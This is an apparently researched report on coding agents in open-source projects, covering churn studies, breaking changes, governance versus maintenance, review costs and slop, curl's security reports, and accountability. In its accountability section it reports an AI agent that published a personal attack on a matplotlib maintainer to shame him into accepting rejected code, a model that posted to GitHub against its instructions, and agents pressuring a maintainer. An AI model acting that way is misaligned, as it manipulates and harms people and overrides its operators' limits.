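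Rahman and colleagues also applied Popescu and colleagues' approach to their own data. Across all projects, 91.7% of lines written by people survived three weeks, compared with 81.8% for Claude Code and 96.1% for Copilot. Within the same projects, only Copilot's code differed clearly from people's, and it lasted longer. Much of the apparent gap between agents and people therefore comes from differences between the projects they work on.

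Code survival doesn't show whether later changes repaired the code or built on it. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tried to separate the two in 182 projects that used agents regularly between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers changed agent-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written ones, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 49% higher for agent-written lines. The true difference could be anywhere from 5% to 112%. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines.

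This is the strongest sign of a quality problem, but it depends on how researchers decide what counts as a bug fix. In one project, a commit labelled "fix" only restyled 128 of Devin's lines to pass an automatic check. Rahman and colleagues found that agents' code received 32% less corrective work than human code when they sorted commits mainly by keywords, and 37% more when they used language models, though neither difference was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's classifier agreed closely with a person on a sample of 100 commits, so their result may well hold for the projects they studied.

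High churn alone is therefore poor evidence of bad code. A project judging its own agent should compare the agent's changes with human changes to the same parts of the code, and count how many later commits fixed faults. It should also keep reviewing the agent's pull requests. Xia and Miller found that developers changed agents' code sooner, relative to human code, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. For each additional 10 percentage points in that share, the rate at which developers changed agents' code, relative to human code, was about 6% higher. This is only a correlation, and the six project characteristics they tested explained a combined 6% of the variation between projects.

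### Breaking changes

A clean-up can stay in the code for years even if it caused damage on its first day by introducing a breaking change, which alters something that other programs rely on. For example, an agent might rename a function that other programs call. The project's own tests may all pass, because the agent has updated them to use the new name.

In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) searched popular Python projects for code changes that can break other software. The agent pull requests they studied end on 1 August 2025, so the results don't cover later agents. After excluding tests, examples and other secondary files, they had 23,333 patches from agents and 36,991 from people, where a patch is one commit's changes to one file. They used a program to check the patches for 17 kinds of potentially breaking change, such as removing a function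 or changing its parameters.

Overall, 3.45% of agents' patches contained a potential breaking change, compared with 7.40% of human ones. The order reversed for some kinds of work:

| Type of change | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvement | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
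| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |

The study's title sums this up as agents being safe when they build and risky when they maintain. Performance work is an exception. Ferdous and colleagues count it as building, but the agents' rate for it was more than four times the human rate.

The pull requests also differed greatly in size, with the human ones averaging about 36 patches and the agents' about five. A few very large human changes, or a few agents that renamed things throughout a project, could therefore have changed the rates considerably. The study doesn't report how many pull requests each figure in the table is based on.

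The breaks are also only potential. The program flags the removal of a function even if nobody uses it, so it could count a dead-code agent's correct deletions as breaks. Upkeep involves a lot of removing and renaming, which may explain part of the higher rate, but not why agents' rate was higher than people's on the same type of task.

The finding is still a reason for maintainers to be careful with scheduled clean-ups, which reviewers may approve with little scrutiny because they look dull. A static analyser can show that a library never calls one of its own functions, but not whether other people's programs do. A project can limit its clean-up agent to internal code, or add a CI check that compares the public functions before and after each change and blocks the merge if any have been removed.

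## Where routine maintenance ends and project governance begins

A CI check can detect that a change removes a public function, but somebody has to decide whether the benefit of removing it is worth the disruption. Maintainers may have good reasons to drop an old function even though some users' programs will stop working. Better tests would not settle the question, because people can agree about what a change does and still disagree about whether they want it.

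Such choices are governance decisions. They concern a project's aims, scope, rules, roles or membership, and require someone with the authority to make them. Routine maintenance is recurring work whose results people can check against a standard the project already has. A single pull request often involves both.

### Who decides, and why others accept it

*The governance of free/open source software projects* (Markus, 2007) reviews how researchers had defined governance and whether they treated it as one thing or several. Treating governance as several things is useful for automation, because a project can let an agent help with one area and keep it out of another.

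| Area | A typical decision |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether a feature belongs in the project at all |
| Roadmap | Which problems to work on next |
| Public interfaces | Which functions other programs may rely on, and for how long |
| Licence | On what terms other people may use the code |
| Conduct rules | What behaviour gets someone banned |
| Release policy | How often to release, and which old versions still get fixes |
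| Roles | Who may merge, publish and vote |

Projects differ in who makes these decisions. A guide from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2017) distinguishes four models: benevolent dictatorship, meritocracy, delegated governance and dynamic governance. Under a benevolent dictatorship, one person, often the founder, makes the final decision on everything in the table. Python divides the same powers among its core team, Steering Council and release managers.

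Volunteers usually obey these people, though they don't have to. *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (O'Mahony and Ferraro, 2007) traces how this worked over 13 years at Debian, a free operating system based on the Linux kernel. Debian's founder listened to contributors but had the final say, and when he left in 1996 he chose his successor. The new leader began calling himself president and launched projects to organise the growing community, but members resisted. "You had to lead where people would follow otherwise they would just walk off," he recalled. He proposed an elected board, but several developers persuaded him to withdraw from the election.

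The third leader promised to be less directive and led the drafting of a constitution, which 357 developers ratified. The constitution defines and limits the project leader's powers. The leader must respect the developers' consensus and has no more say over the code than any other member. A separate committee settles technical disputes but needs a three-quarters majority to overrule a developer. Any member can propose a general resolution, a vote of the whole membership that can reverse a leader's decision or remove the leader. Members used this power only five times in eight years. In 2006, some members tried to recall a leader, but the membership voted to keep the leader.

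Debian's members accepted leaders because they had agreed on what a leader could do and knew how to remove one. O'Mahony and Ferraro found that technical skill mattered but was not enough, and that members increasingly valued skill at building the organisation. An agent's accuracy is a kind of technical skill. If the second leader had handed his decisions to a very accurate agent, members would still have complained that nobody had given him the authority.

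Every project with more than one contributor has to keep people willing to go along with its decisions, even though few are as formal as Debian and many small ones have never held a vote. *The emergence of governance norms in volunteer-driven open source communities* describes a contradiction in which contributors want authority to stay with the people doing the work, but protecting that arrangement requires effective ways to make and enforce decisions. The paper recommends that communities write explicit rules for this instead of putting them off.

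Once a project has written a rule, applying it can become routine. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (2026) lists 33 governance practices based on three deep-learning communities. One is to specify whether contributors may claim an issue and when somebody else may take over an inactive claim. If a project sets the limit at 30 days, an agent can easily find and release claims that have been inactive for longer. Choosing 30 days instead of 90 is a governance decision, because it determines how long volunteers with jobs and families can pause their work before they may lose a claim. Another practice is to document a decision process for substantial design changes, with a separate proposal template when an ordinary issue or pull request would hold too little information.

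### Four tests, and why none is enough alone

One way to tell routine maintenance from project governance is to ask whether anyone can check the result. This test follows from the definition of routine maintenance, and it works well for labels, spelling and failed builds. But a check often covers only part of a decision, as with Vercel's blocked-domains setting.

Mistakes do less damage when they can be undone, so an action's reversibility helps show how careful an agent needs to be, but it is a poor guide to who should decide. A project can reopen a rejected request with one click, but rejecting it was still a decision about scope. A scheduled bug-fix release is much harder to take back, even if preparing it involves only routine steps.

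One way to separate maintenance from governance is to ask who an agent's mistakes affect. People who run an agent soon notice mistakes that waste their own time, but they may miss those that affect others, as the dispute over AUTOSEL's backport suggestions showed. The others affected can reasonably claim a say in how the agent works. But almost any change burdens someone, so a project that applied this test strictly would treat nearly all maintenance as governance.

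Some decisions need a legitimate decider, someone whom the project's members accept as entitled to make the choice. One way to identify such decisions is to imagine that a stranger made the choice and got it right. Members won't mind if a stranger corrects a spelling mistake, but they will object if a stranger appoints a new maintainer, even an excellent one. This test comes closest to separating maintenance from governance, though its result depends on what the members care about, and they may disagree.

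| Action | Check | Undo | Who bears an error | Legitimate decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo fix in the documentation | Yes, by reading it | Easily | Hardly anyone | Not needed |
| Duplicate label | Mostly, by comparing the two reports | Easily | The reporter, if people stop reading the issue | Not needed |
| Closing a request as "not planned" | Only if a written rule covers it | Easily, unless the requester has given up | Everyone who wanted the feature | Usually needed |
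| Security release | The fix, but not the best moment to publish it | No, once users have installed it | All users | Needed for the timing and for what to disclose |
| New public interface | Whether it works, but not whether it belongs | Only by breaking programs that use it | Users and future maintainers | Needed |
| Granting merge rights | The person's record, but not their future conduct | The rights, but not everything done with them | The whole project | Needed |

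Any of these actions can become a governance decision, depending on the details. An agent that corrects "recieve" to "receive" in a help page has fixed a typo. If the same misspelling is the name of a public function, correcting it breaks every program that calls the function, and someone has to decide whether the correct spelling is worth the breakage. Labeling an issue "duplicate" is harmless until the project adds a bot that closes every issue with that label. After that, applying the label effectively rejects the issue.

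Closing a request as "not planned" is the riskiest case, because the action is the same whatever the reason. If someone requests a fix to a version that the project stopped supporting last year, an agent can check the version number and close the issue under the existing policy. But closing a request for a feature that nobody has considered before decides the project's scope. An agent with permission to close issues can do both unless a separate control prevents it.

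Careful human review of a security release leaves users exposed while they wait, but rushing the review risks a bad release, and users can't get back the hours they spend recovering from one. A project can reduce this conflict by deciding in advance who may publish in an emergency and by letting an agent prepare everything that person needs.

Merging a pull request involves deciding to accept a change and then carrying out that decision. The developers of Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, kept the decision for themselves and built a rule-based bot to carry it out when a maintainer asks it to in a comment. According to *Advantages of maintaining a multi-task project-specific bot* (2022), the bot first checks that the person has the authority to merge and that the change meets the team's requirements for reviews, labels and the target branch. The bot soon became the usual way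 to merge, partly because new maintainers no longer had to use a difficult script.

Statistics can obscure the difference between maintenance and governance. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) studied Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis. After adjusting for other characteristics, it found that pull requests with auto-merge, a setting that merges a change once all conditions are met, had about 154 times the odds of getting merged. People tend to switch auto-merge on for changes they already want, so this result doesn't show that software was making Galaxy's decisions.

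### A rule for letting an agent act alone

For work with a checkable result, a project can compare the average loss from errors with the cost of checking for them. Let *p* be the probability that the agent makes an error, *L* the loss from an error and *C* the cost of a human check. Without a check, the average loss per action is *p* × *L*. If a check would catch every error, the agent should act alone when *p* × *L* < *C*.

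The figures in this table are invented, and all times are in minutes of human work.

| Action | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *C* | Act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a typo in the documentation | 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 2 | Yes |
| Add a descriptive label | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Close an issue as a duplicate | 5% | 120 | 6 | 3 | No |
| Publish a security release | 1% | 6,000 | 60 | 30 | No |

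The agent in this example makes ten times as many errors with labels as with releases, yet only the labels are safe to leave to it. The highest error rate a project should tolerate is *C* divided by *L*, which is 20% for labels, 2.5% for closing duplicates and 0.5% for security releases. If a better model brought the error rate for duplicates down to 2%, the project should stop checking them. For this kind of work, the limits on an agent should loosen as models improve.

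The rule is harder to apply when people miss errors too. Suppose a hurried maintainer catches only 40% of wrongly closed duplicates. Each check then prevents an average loss of 2.4 minutes but takes three, so it isn't worth doing. The agent is still no safer, so the project needs a better check or should have the agent suggest duplicates without closing them.

Average error rates can also mislead. In the EDK II test, the model that was best at finding invalid bug reports still missed most of them, even though its overall accuracy was high. A project should therefore estimate *p* separately for each kind of mistake.

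A harder problem is deciding whose losses to count. In the duplicate example, the reporter loses perhaps 110 of the 120 minutes working out what happened and making the case again. If the maintainers count only their own ten minutes, the expected loss drops from six minutes to half a minute, and under the rule they would let the agent close issues unchecked. Whether to count the reporter's time is a governance decision that the project has to make before it can use the rule.

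For many governance decisions, *p*, the probability that the agent is right, has no definite value. Suppose a user asks the maintainers of a charting library to support three-dimensional charts. One maintainer wants to keep the library small, while another wants it to serve scientists, who need such charts. If an agent reported 95% confidence that the project should refuse, it would be unclear what the other 5% meant, because the maintainers have no agreed answer to compare with the agent's.

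Counting how often an agent disagrees with a project's past decisions is an imperfect way to measure its errors, because those decisions reflect more than the merits of the code. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (2021) found that the outcome of a pull request depended heavily on whether the same person submitted and merged it, how experienced the person merging it was, and whether the contributor was a core member of the project. An agent that learned from such decisions could learn to favour insiders.

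A system trained to match maintainers' earlier choices could at best predict what they would probably have said, but they might want something different this time. Projects change direction, and the system would treat each change as an error.

Governance decisions can go wrong in ways that an agent could detect. They may rest on a false claim about how many people use a feature, or break the project's own procedure. For example, Debian's developers can amend their constitution only with a three-to-one majority, and a program can count the votes. Maintainers can also delegate some decisions in advance by writing a scope statement precise enough for an agent to apply. They could even let the agent decide the project's scope, but the members would have to agree to this and would need a way to overrule the agent if they regretted it.

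### What developers say they would hand over

The best evidence on what developers want to delegate comes from *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025), a July 2025 survey of 860 developers at Microsoft. The developers rated how much tasks mattered, how closely the tasks fitted their sense of identity, how accountable they felt for the results and how demanding the tasks were. They also rated how open they were to AI support and how often they used it.

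Developers were slightly more open to AI, and used it more, for tasks where they felt more accountable, but they wanted to keep the final decision. One said of code review that "my approval puts my name on it". They also used AI more for tasks they identified with, but were less open to its support there. About 97% identified with coding, compared with 31% for documentation, which helps explain why documentation is easier to delegate. Developers particularly resisted AI in mentoring because they saw mentoring as a relationship.

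*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed what the same developers wrote about where they did and didn't want AI. Of the 353 who gave substantial answers about development work, 50.1% wanted help clearing up old code. They wanted the changes in small pull requests, from a system that would stay within limits they had set, much like GitHub's agent that tidies one file a day. In answers about quality and risk, 23.2% of 155 developers wanted an AI assistant to review pull requests but not approve them. They also didn't want AI to decide whether to ship a product, or to run irreversible actions automatically.

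The researchers call this pattern "bounded delegation". Developers were happy for AI to take over the work surrounding their craft, provided it left them the craft itself. The conditions they attached came down to four:

- The system works within stated limits and halts when a decision needs judgement.
- It shows the sources behind its output.
- It admits when evidence is missing or its confidence is low.
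- It gets no more access than the task requires.

Some developers wanted limits even on tasks they thought AI could plausibly do, so the researchers expect developers to keep wanting limits as models improve. That is a plausible reading of the answers, but a bold prediction to base on one survey. The researchers asked outright what people did not want AI to handle, which encourages them to name something. Only about 15% of the 8,000 developers invited replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Some of the caution came from how unreliable the available tools were in mid-2025, and the researchers accept that this part may fade. Nobody has yet asked the same people again whether they would still insist on approving every change.

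Both papers warn that their results may not hold for open source. A Microsoft developer has a salary, a manager and an employer that answers for the product. A volunteer maintainer with 800 open pull requests might hand over more to an agent out of exhaustion, or less because deciding where the project goes may be why they volunteer.

Few studies have asked open-source maintainers which decisions about their repositories they would give to an agent. *Beyond Code* (Nirmani, Khalajzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 198 people with open-source experience, most of them paid participants from a recruitment site, about what they look for as contributors in a project's team. Consistent, clear and polite replies mattered most. When respondents could add their own points, they mentioned inclusive and transparent decision-making. A repository agent could make replies more consistent, but the survey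 did not cover whether people would be satisfied with an answer from a machine, or how they would feel if it turned down their idea.

For now, maintainers' practices are better evidence. The teams at Astro and Vercel have applied automation mainly to work they used to dread or skip, and Vercel's developers still approve every merge.

### The case for AI in governance

Some researchers think AI could help with governance itself. *Charting Uncertain Waters* (Feng, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) offers informed but untested speculation about how AI might affect open-source communities. In its scenarios, AI drafts codes of conduct and contribution guidelines for new projects, answers questions about licences at any hour, and flags behaviour that breaks a project's rules.

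The argument from speed is strongest where delay does harm. If somebody posts abuse on an issue at three in the morning, an agent could hide the comment at once and leave any decision about a ban to a person. Anyone can restore a hidden comment, so the project gets most of the benefit of speed without letting the agent make the more serious decision to ban someone.

Consistency is a more interesting argument, because human maintainers aren't consistent. Nirmani and colleagues cite research in which projects accepted men's pull requests more often than women's when the contributors were outsiders and their gender was identifiable. An agent that never saw a contributor's name couldn't discriminate by it. But language models may treat the same issue differently on two runs, and they may have learned prejudices from human writing. A project would have to test its agent on matched cases before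 claiming that the agent was fairer than the maintainers.

Feng and colleagues also describe how each use could go wrong. AI could give bad legal advice, and contributors could come to feel watched. A generated code of conduct could become a placeholder that people rarely read or enforce. Debian's history suggests why this last risk is serious. Its members argued over their constitution on a mailing list, revised it and voted on it. A language model could now write a similar document in a minute, perhaps a clearer one, but several hundred people came to feel bound by Debian's constitution through arguing over it and voting on it.

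Developers seem to care more about fairness when AI deals with people. Asked to choose five of eight principles for AI tools, 85% of developers in the Microsoft survey chose reliability and safety, 72% chose transparency and only 32% chose fairness. But the estimated chance that a typical developer would choose fairness was about 17% for development work and 39% for work such as documentation and mentoring. Deciding on someone's feature request or conduct is closer to the second kind of work.

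Feng and colleagues do not settle how a community could keep governance decisions made by AI transparent and open to challenge. At a minimum, a contributor whose request an agent has closed would need to know which rule and facts the agent relied on. A fluent explanation is not enough, since AUTOSEL's operator once sent out a model's reasons for a backport without reading them. The contributor would also need to reach a person who can reverse the decision. If appeals went back to the same agent, a contributor with a good case who could not persuade it would have no other way to appeal.

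## Review cost, reliability and accountability

Letting contributors appeal to a person takes maintainers' time. Many maintainers say they already have too little, and they give this as one of the main reasons for restricting AI. They also say that AI-written work can look right and still be wrong, and that an agent cannot take responsibility for what it submits. Maintainers first made most of these complaints about outside agents, but some also apply to agents they run themselves.

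### The time a bad pull request takes

Writing even a poor change to an unfamiliar program used to take an evening or more, which discouraged people from sending changes they didn't care about. A coding agent can produce one in minutes, but a maintainer still has to review it. *To Ban or not to Ban* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, who said that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". Developers often call the worst of these changes AI slop. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) defines slop as large numbers of low-quality, often inaccurate contributions, including those that would take longer to fix than to write from scratch.

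Review cost is the human time needed to decide whether a project should accept a submission. Suppose a project receives *N* pull requests a month and a share *q* of them are low quality. If a maintainer spends *b* minutes on each of those and *g* minutes on each of the others, the monthly review time *T* is:

*T* = *N* × [*q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *g*]

*Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports on a survey of developers by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects. The estimated share of incoming pull requests that are low-quality and AI-generated, *q*, is 25% overall and 31% in larger projects. The table applies those shares to a project that receives 100 pull requests a month and shows the time it loses to the bad ones. The values of *b* are invented.

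| Time to reject one bad pull request | Monthly loss at 25% | Monthly loss at 31% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 10 hours 20 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 25 hours | 31 hours |

The time this project spends reviewing bad pull requests depends far more on how quickly a maintainer can recognise them than on whether they make up 25% or 31% of the total. Reviewing them takes about an hour a month if they are obviously bad, but most of a working week if each takes as long to judge as a good one.

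The two percentages are rough. Only 234 contributors and maintainers took part, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, and only some of them maintained large projects (those with more than 50 contributors). Respondents gave estimates and did not count pull requests. The Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, which appears to be the same survey, was open to anyone who contributed to or maintained open-source software, and offered a discount on training in return. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to take 15 or 20 minutes to answer. It is also unclear exactly what respondents were estimating, because Carter describes the submissions as low-quality and AI-generated, while Help Net Security describes them as low quality or AI-generated, which would include good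 changes written with AI.

In the same survey, 61% of contributors said they check AI-assisted code line by line and test it thoroughly before submitting it, and only 5% admitted to little or no review. These answers are hard to reconcile with a quarter of all pull requests being slop. People who send slop may not answer surveys about open source, or a few people may send a lot of it. Contributors may also overstate how careful they are.

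The complaint that reviewing has become harder has more support. Carter reports that 64% of maintainers of large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews, and that burnout had replaced code quality as their main worry. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, and 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. The researchers recruited some of them from projects where agents were known to be active, so the figure may be too high for open source as a whole.

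Even a correct change can take a lot of work to review. If the author gives no reason for it, has tested nothing beyond CI and won't be around to maintain it, the reviewer has to make up for that. Rahman, Alam and colleagues call this missing work "reviewability debt". They cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

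Automation was already taking up developers' attention before language models. For *Don't Disturb Me* (2021), Wessel and colleagues interviewed 21 people who maintained projects, contributed to them or built bots. A central complaint was noise from bots on pull requests, which overwhelmed and distracted developers. Projects often install such bots themselves, so a project's own repository agent can cause the same problem. Maintainers can limit or switch off their own agent, but they have much less control over how many pull requests strangers' agents send.

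### Work that looks right and isn't

Yang, He and Zhou read the AI rules of 67 prominent projects and communities as they stood in February 2026, along with discussions of those rules, and grouped the maintainers' concerns into seven areas. Because they looked for projects that already had such rules, the study shows what maintainers object to but not how many object. The examples in the table come from the study, but the last column is a judgement about what would happen if AI tools produced better work.

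| Area | Example of an objection | Would better output remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Docusaurus, a documentation tool, receives 1,000-line changes that add features nobody requested | No, because someone still has to decide whether the project wants them |
| Discussion | typescript-eslint, a code checker, receives descriptions that only repeat the code changes in words | Mostly, if the tool knows why the author made the change |
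| Issue reports | NewPipe, a video app, receives long reports that leave out critical information | Partly, because some of that information is known only to the reporter |
| Security reports | curl, a data transfer tool, has to investigate invented vulnerabilities urgently | Mostly |
| Incentives | Rewards for security reports encourage people to make problems up | No, because a guess would still cost almost nothing |
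| Copyright | QEMU, which imitates computer hardware, rejects AI-generated code because its legal status is unsettled | No |
| Platforms | Developers of the Zig programming language say GitHub's Copilot expands short bug reports and adds false details | Mostly |

Faulty work takes the most effort to review when it looks finished. The developers of Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security, said some AI-assisted submissions looked neat but did "nothing it said it did". Tidy code, a full description and a set of tests used to be some evidence of care, because they took effort to produce. An agent can supply them whether or not the change works, so reviewers have to check what the code does. The high rejection rate for AI-generated reproducers suggests a similar problem in bug reports, although that sample was small.

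In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had openly dismissed with a term such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or a label. After removing false matches, they found 1,786 pull requests in 76 repositories. The number rose from a handful a month in early 2025 to more than 320 a month between May and July 2026.

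Projects merged only 11 of the pull requests labelled as slop. Maintainers have usually decided against a pull request by the time they label it slop, so the low number is not evidence about AI-written pull requests in general. The problem may also extend beyond the 76 of 10,000 projects with labelled pull requests, because maintainers may reject slop without labelling it. Two projects, the AI library Transformers and the Python library Click, supplied about 42% of the sample.

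Maintainers gave no reason for rejecting 439 of the pull requests. For others, they cited a fix that didn't solve the problem 64 times and a failed build 42 times. But they also called 92 changes pointless and said 76 duplicated another open pull request. Another 46 addressed a fault that never occurs in practice or added something nobody had discussed. An agent that wrote better code would still have many of these pull requests rejected unless it also learned more about the project.

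In 117 cases, maintainers rejected a change only because it looked AI-generated. That is a weak reason, and Raskin and colleagues accept that maintainers may have mistaken some inexperienced people's work for AI's.

Half of the unmerged pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours. This measures how long they stayed open, not how long anyone spent reading them, but it suggests that maintainers quickly recognised many of them as slop. The bad submissions that burden maintainers most are probably the ones nobody recognises as slop, which a search for that label will not find.

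### How better reports affected curl

AI tools improved enough at curl to test some of these objections. Phones, cars, televisions and servers use curl to transfer data, so a flaw in it can affect a huge number of people. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written publicly about the project's security reports, both when most were worthless and after they improved.

In 2019, the curl project began paying rewards for reports of genuine vulnerabilities. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine and about 20% were AI slop, according to Stenberg (2025). The rest included what he called "human slop", though he suspected that AI had a part in some of it. When curl ended the rewards on 1 February 2026, fewer than one report in twenty was useful, according to a summary of Stenberg's talk *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Fewer reports arrived after that, but according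 to his weekly update of 12 February, some were still slop.

The change came in March, when curl returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had left a month earlier. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published on 22 April, Stenberg wrote that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and almost all involved AI. In his 18 April update, he had called them a "high volume high quality flood".

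When someone asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg replied in a social media thread, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the rewards may have discouraged people who were guessing for money, but it can't explain the improvement elsewhere. In a poll that Stenberg describes as informal, developers from more than 20 other projects, including Django, Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend.

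The curl project did not have fewer reports to reject when it confirmed a larger share of them. In the first half of 2025, it received about two reports a week and confirmed 5% of them, leaving roughly two a week unconfirmed. In the week covered by Stenberg's update of 11 April 2026, it received seven and confirmed one, leaving six. Some of the unconfirmed reports were still useful. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg writes that about 43% of the vulnerability reports earlier that year described an ordinary bug.

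A genuine report also creates more work than an invented one. Someone has to verify the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a patch, find when the bug entered the code, publish an advisory and keep in touch with the person who found it. By late May, when Stenberg published *The pressure*, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. It had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, with about half the release cycle left. Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time, and that he was worried about his teammates.

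The same thing can happen with pull requests. Suppose the project that receives 100 a month spends 20 minutes rejecting each bad one and an hour reviewing each good one. If a quarter are bad, review takes about 83 hours a month. If the total doubles and only 5% are bad, it takes about 193 hours. AI can speed up reviewing too, and Help Net Security reports that people who use it say it cuts their review time by more than 40%. Even with a 40% saving, the project would need 116 hours. It would get more good changes, but someone would have to spend 33 more hours a month on review than before.

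A project can leave a good pull request unread if nobody needs the feature. An accurate security report is much harder to ignore, because an attacker with the same tools may find the same flaw. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that opponents of AI often advise him to ignore AI-written reports, but that doing so would leave curl's users vulnerable. It would also mean rejecting practically everything, since AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had recently received.

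Better tools still make plausible mistakes. In May 2026 curl received a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model. After hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug.

A different AI scan produced 45 findings, of which curl's team accepted five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. One of the other four suggested a fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it reported. Because 41 of the findings were real problems, a reviewer could easily have trusted that one too.

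Better AI has therefore done much more to reduce invented reports than to reduce review time. At curl, the review burden grew even as the reports improved. The extra work is harder to refuse because some of it was worth doing.

### Who answers for an agent's work

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, rejected a pull request from an AI agent. He says in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him, in an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He did not know who owned the agent.

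The agent had proposed a small performance improvement for an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the pull request because the issue was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *a human software engineer rejected an ai agents code change request*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused him of prejudice. The agent seems to have run on OpenClaw, the program that the unauthorised Cline release installed on users' computers in the same month.

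The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder reports that they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open source without human help. They said they had neither asked for the blog post nor read it before the agent published it, and they apologised. An anonymous account is hard to check, so the agent may have had more human direction than the operator admits. Either way, Shambaugh could close the pull request, but at the time he knew of no person to hold responsible for what followed.

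Other reports of agents acting badly on public projects followed. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that agents had pressured a real maintainer.

Projects that ask for accountability are usually concerned with ordinary problems, such as getting answers about a change during review. The developers of CloudNativePG, which helps companies run databases, hold the human contributor solely responsible for a change, and their policy rules out "The AI generated it" as an answer. A reviewer may need to know why the contributor chose one design over another. If the contributor just passes each question to a chatbot and pastes back the reply, the reviewer is effectively supervising somebody else's AI, which the maintainers of typescript-eslint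 say they don't want to do.

A capable agent could answer many of these questions well and revise its code promptly, but it can't sign a contributor agreement, and nobody can rely on it to keep a promise to repair the change next year. A human contributor who misleads a project risks losing the maintainers' trust, whereas an anonymous operator can open a new account for the agent. These problems would remain even if the agent wrote perfect code. Stenberg says of curl that writing a piece of code is a small job compared with maintaining it for decades.

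Human contributors whom maintainers don't know aren't very accountable either. Many submit one change and disappear, leaving the maintainers to look after the code. Accountability is therefore a better reason to require a person who understands each change and will respond during review than to reject all AI-assisted work. Reviewers in the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues largely agreed. They didn't reject pull requests simply because AI had written them, but they wanted evidence that a person had checked the code and someone to take ownership of it after the merge.

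### Objections that reach a maintainer's own agent

Several of these problems disappear when maintainers run the agent themselves. They know who operates it, they choose its tasks, and they can cap the number of pull requests it opens. Nobody is using it to collect a reward for an invented vulnerability. The matplotlib agent's anonymity and the flood of unrequested features at Docusaurus are therefore good reasons to control outside agents but poor reasons to restrict the project's own.

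However, if the copyright status of AI-generated code is uncertain, as QEMU's developers believe, it is just as uncertain when a maintainer's agent writes the code.

AI-generated changes can burden reviewers even when they come from a project's own agents or senior members. At Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, a member of the technical steering committee submitted a 19,000-line pull request generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers responded with a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. The committee member was accountable and knew the project well, but others still had to review 19,000 lines. A maintainer's agent can burden colleagues in the same way, and kernel developers complained that AUTOSEL did.

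AI tools that maintainers use themselves also make plausible mistakes. Stenberg accepted the offer of a Mythos scan, and his team still spent hours checking its claims. The result was worse for Steve Ruiz, the founder of the drawing tool tldraw, who used AI to write issues. According to RedMonk, contributors gave these poor issues to their own AI tools, which produced pull requests based on the errors in them. An unchecked agent on a public project can therefore lead to the same low-quality contributions that its maintainers complain about.

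Many maintainers nonetheless find AI useful for checking other people's work. Carter reports that 77% use it for tasks such as summarising complicated code, catching bugs and looking for vulnerabilities. Stenberg estimates that AI scanners led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and AI tools also review the project's pull requests. In *A human in control*, he writes that human reviews are much better overall, but AI often finds another problem or two in a complicated change after people have run out of comments.

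These maintainers choose when to use the tool, can dismiss a bad comment and remain responsible for the merge. But this works only if a person examines the change. Help Net Security reports that about a quarter of maintainers have no check in place for AI-assisted code. A maintainer who reads only an AI summary of an AI-written change may approve code that nobody has read.

At curl, people decide whether to merge each change, and Stenberg says they stand behind everything they merge. He also wants to know how curl works. He no longer remembers every detail, but he thinks knowing most of the code helps him find bugs, support users and make better design decisions.

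## Newcomers, ownership and community

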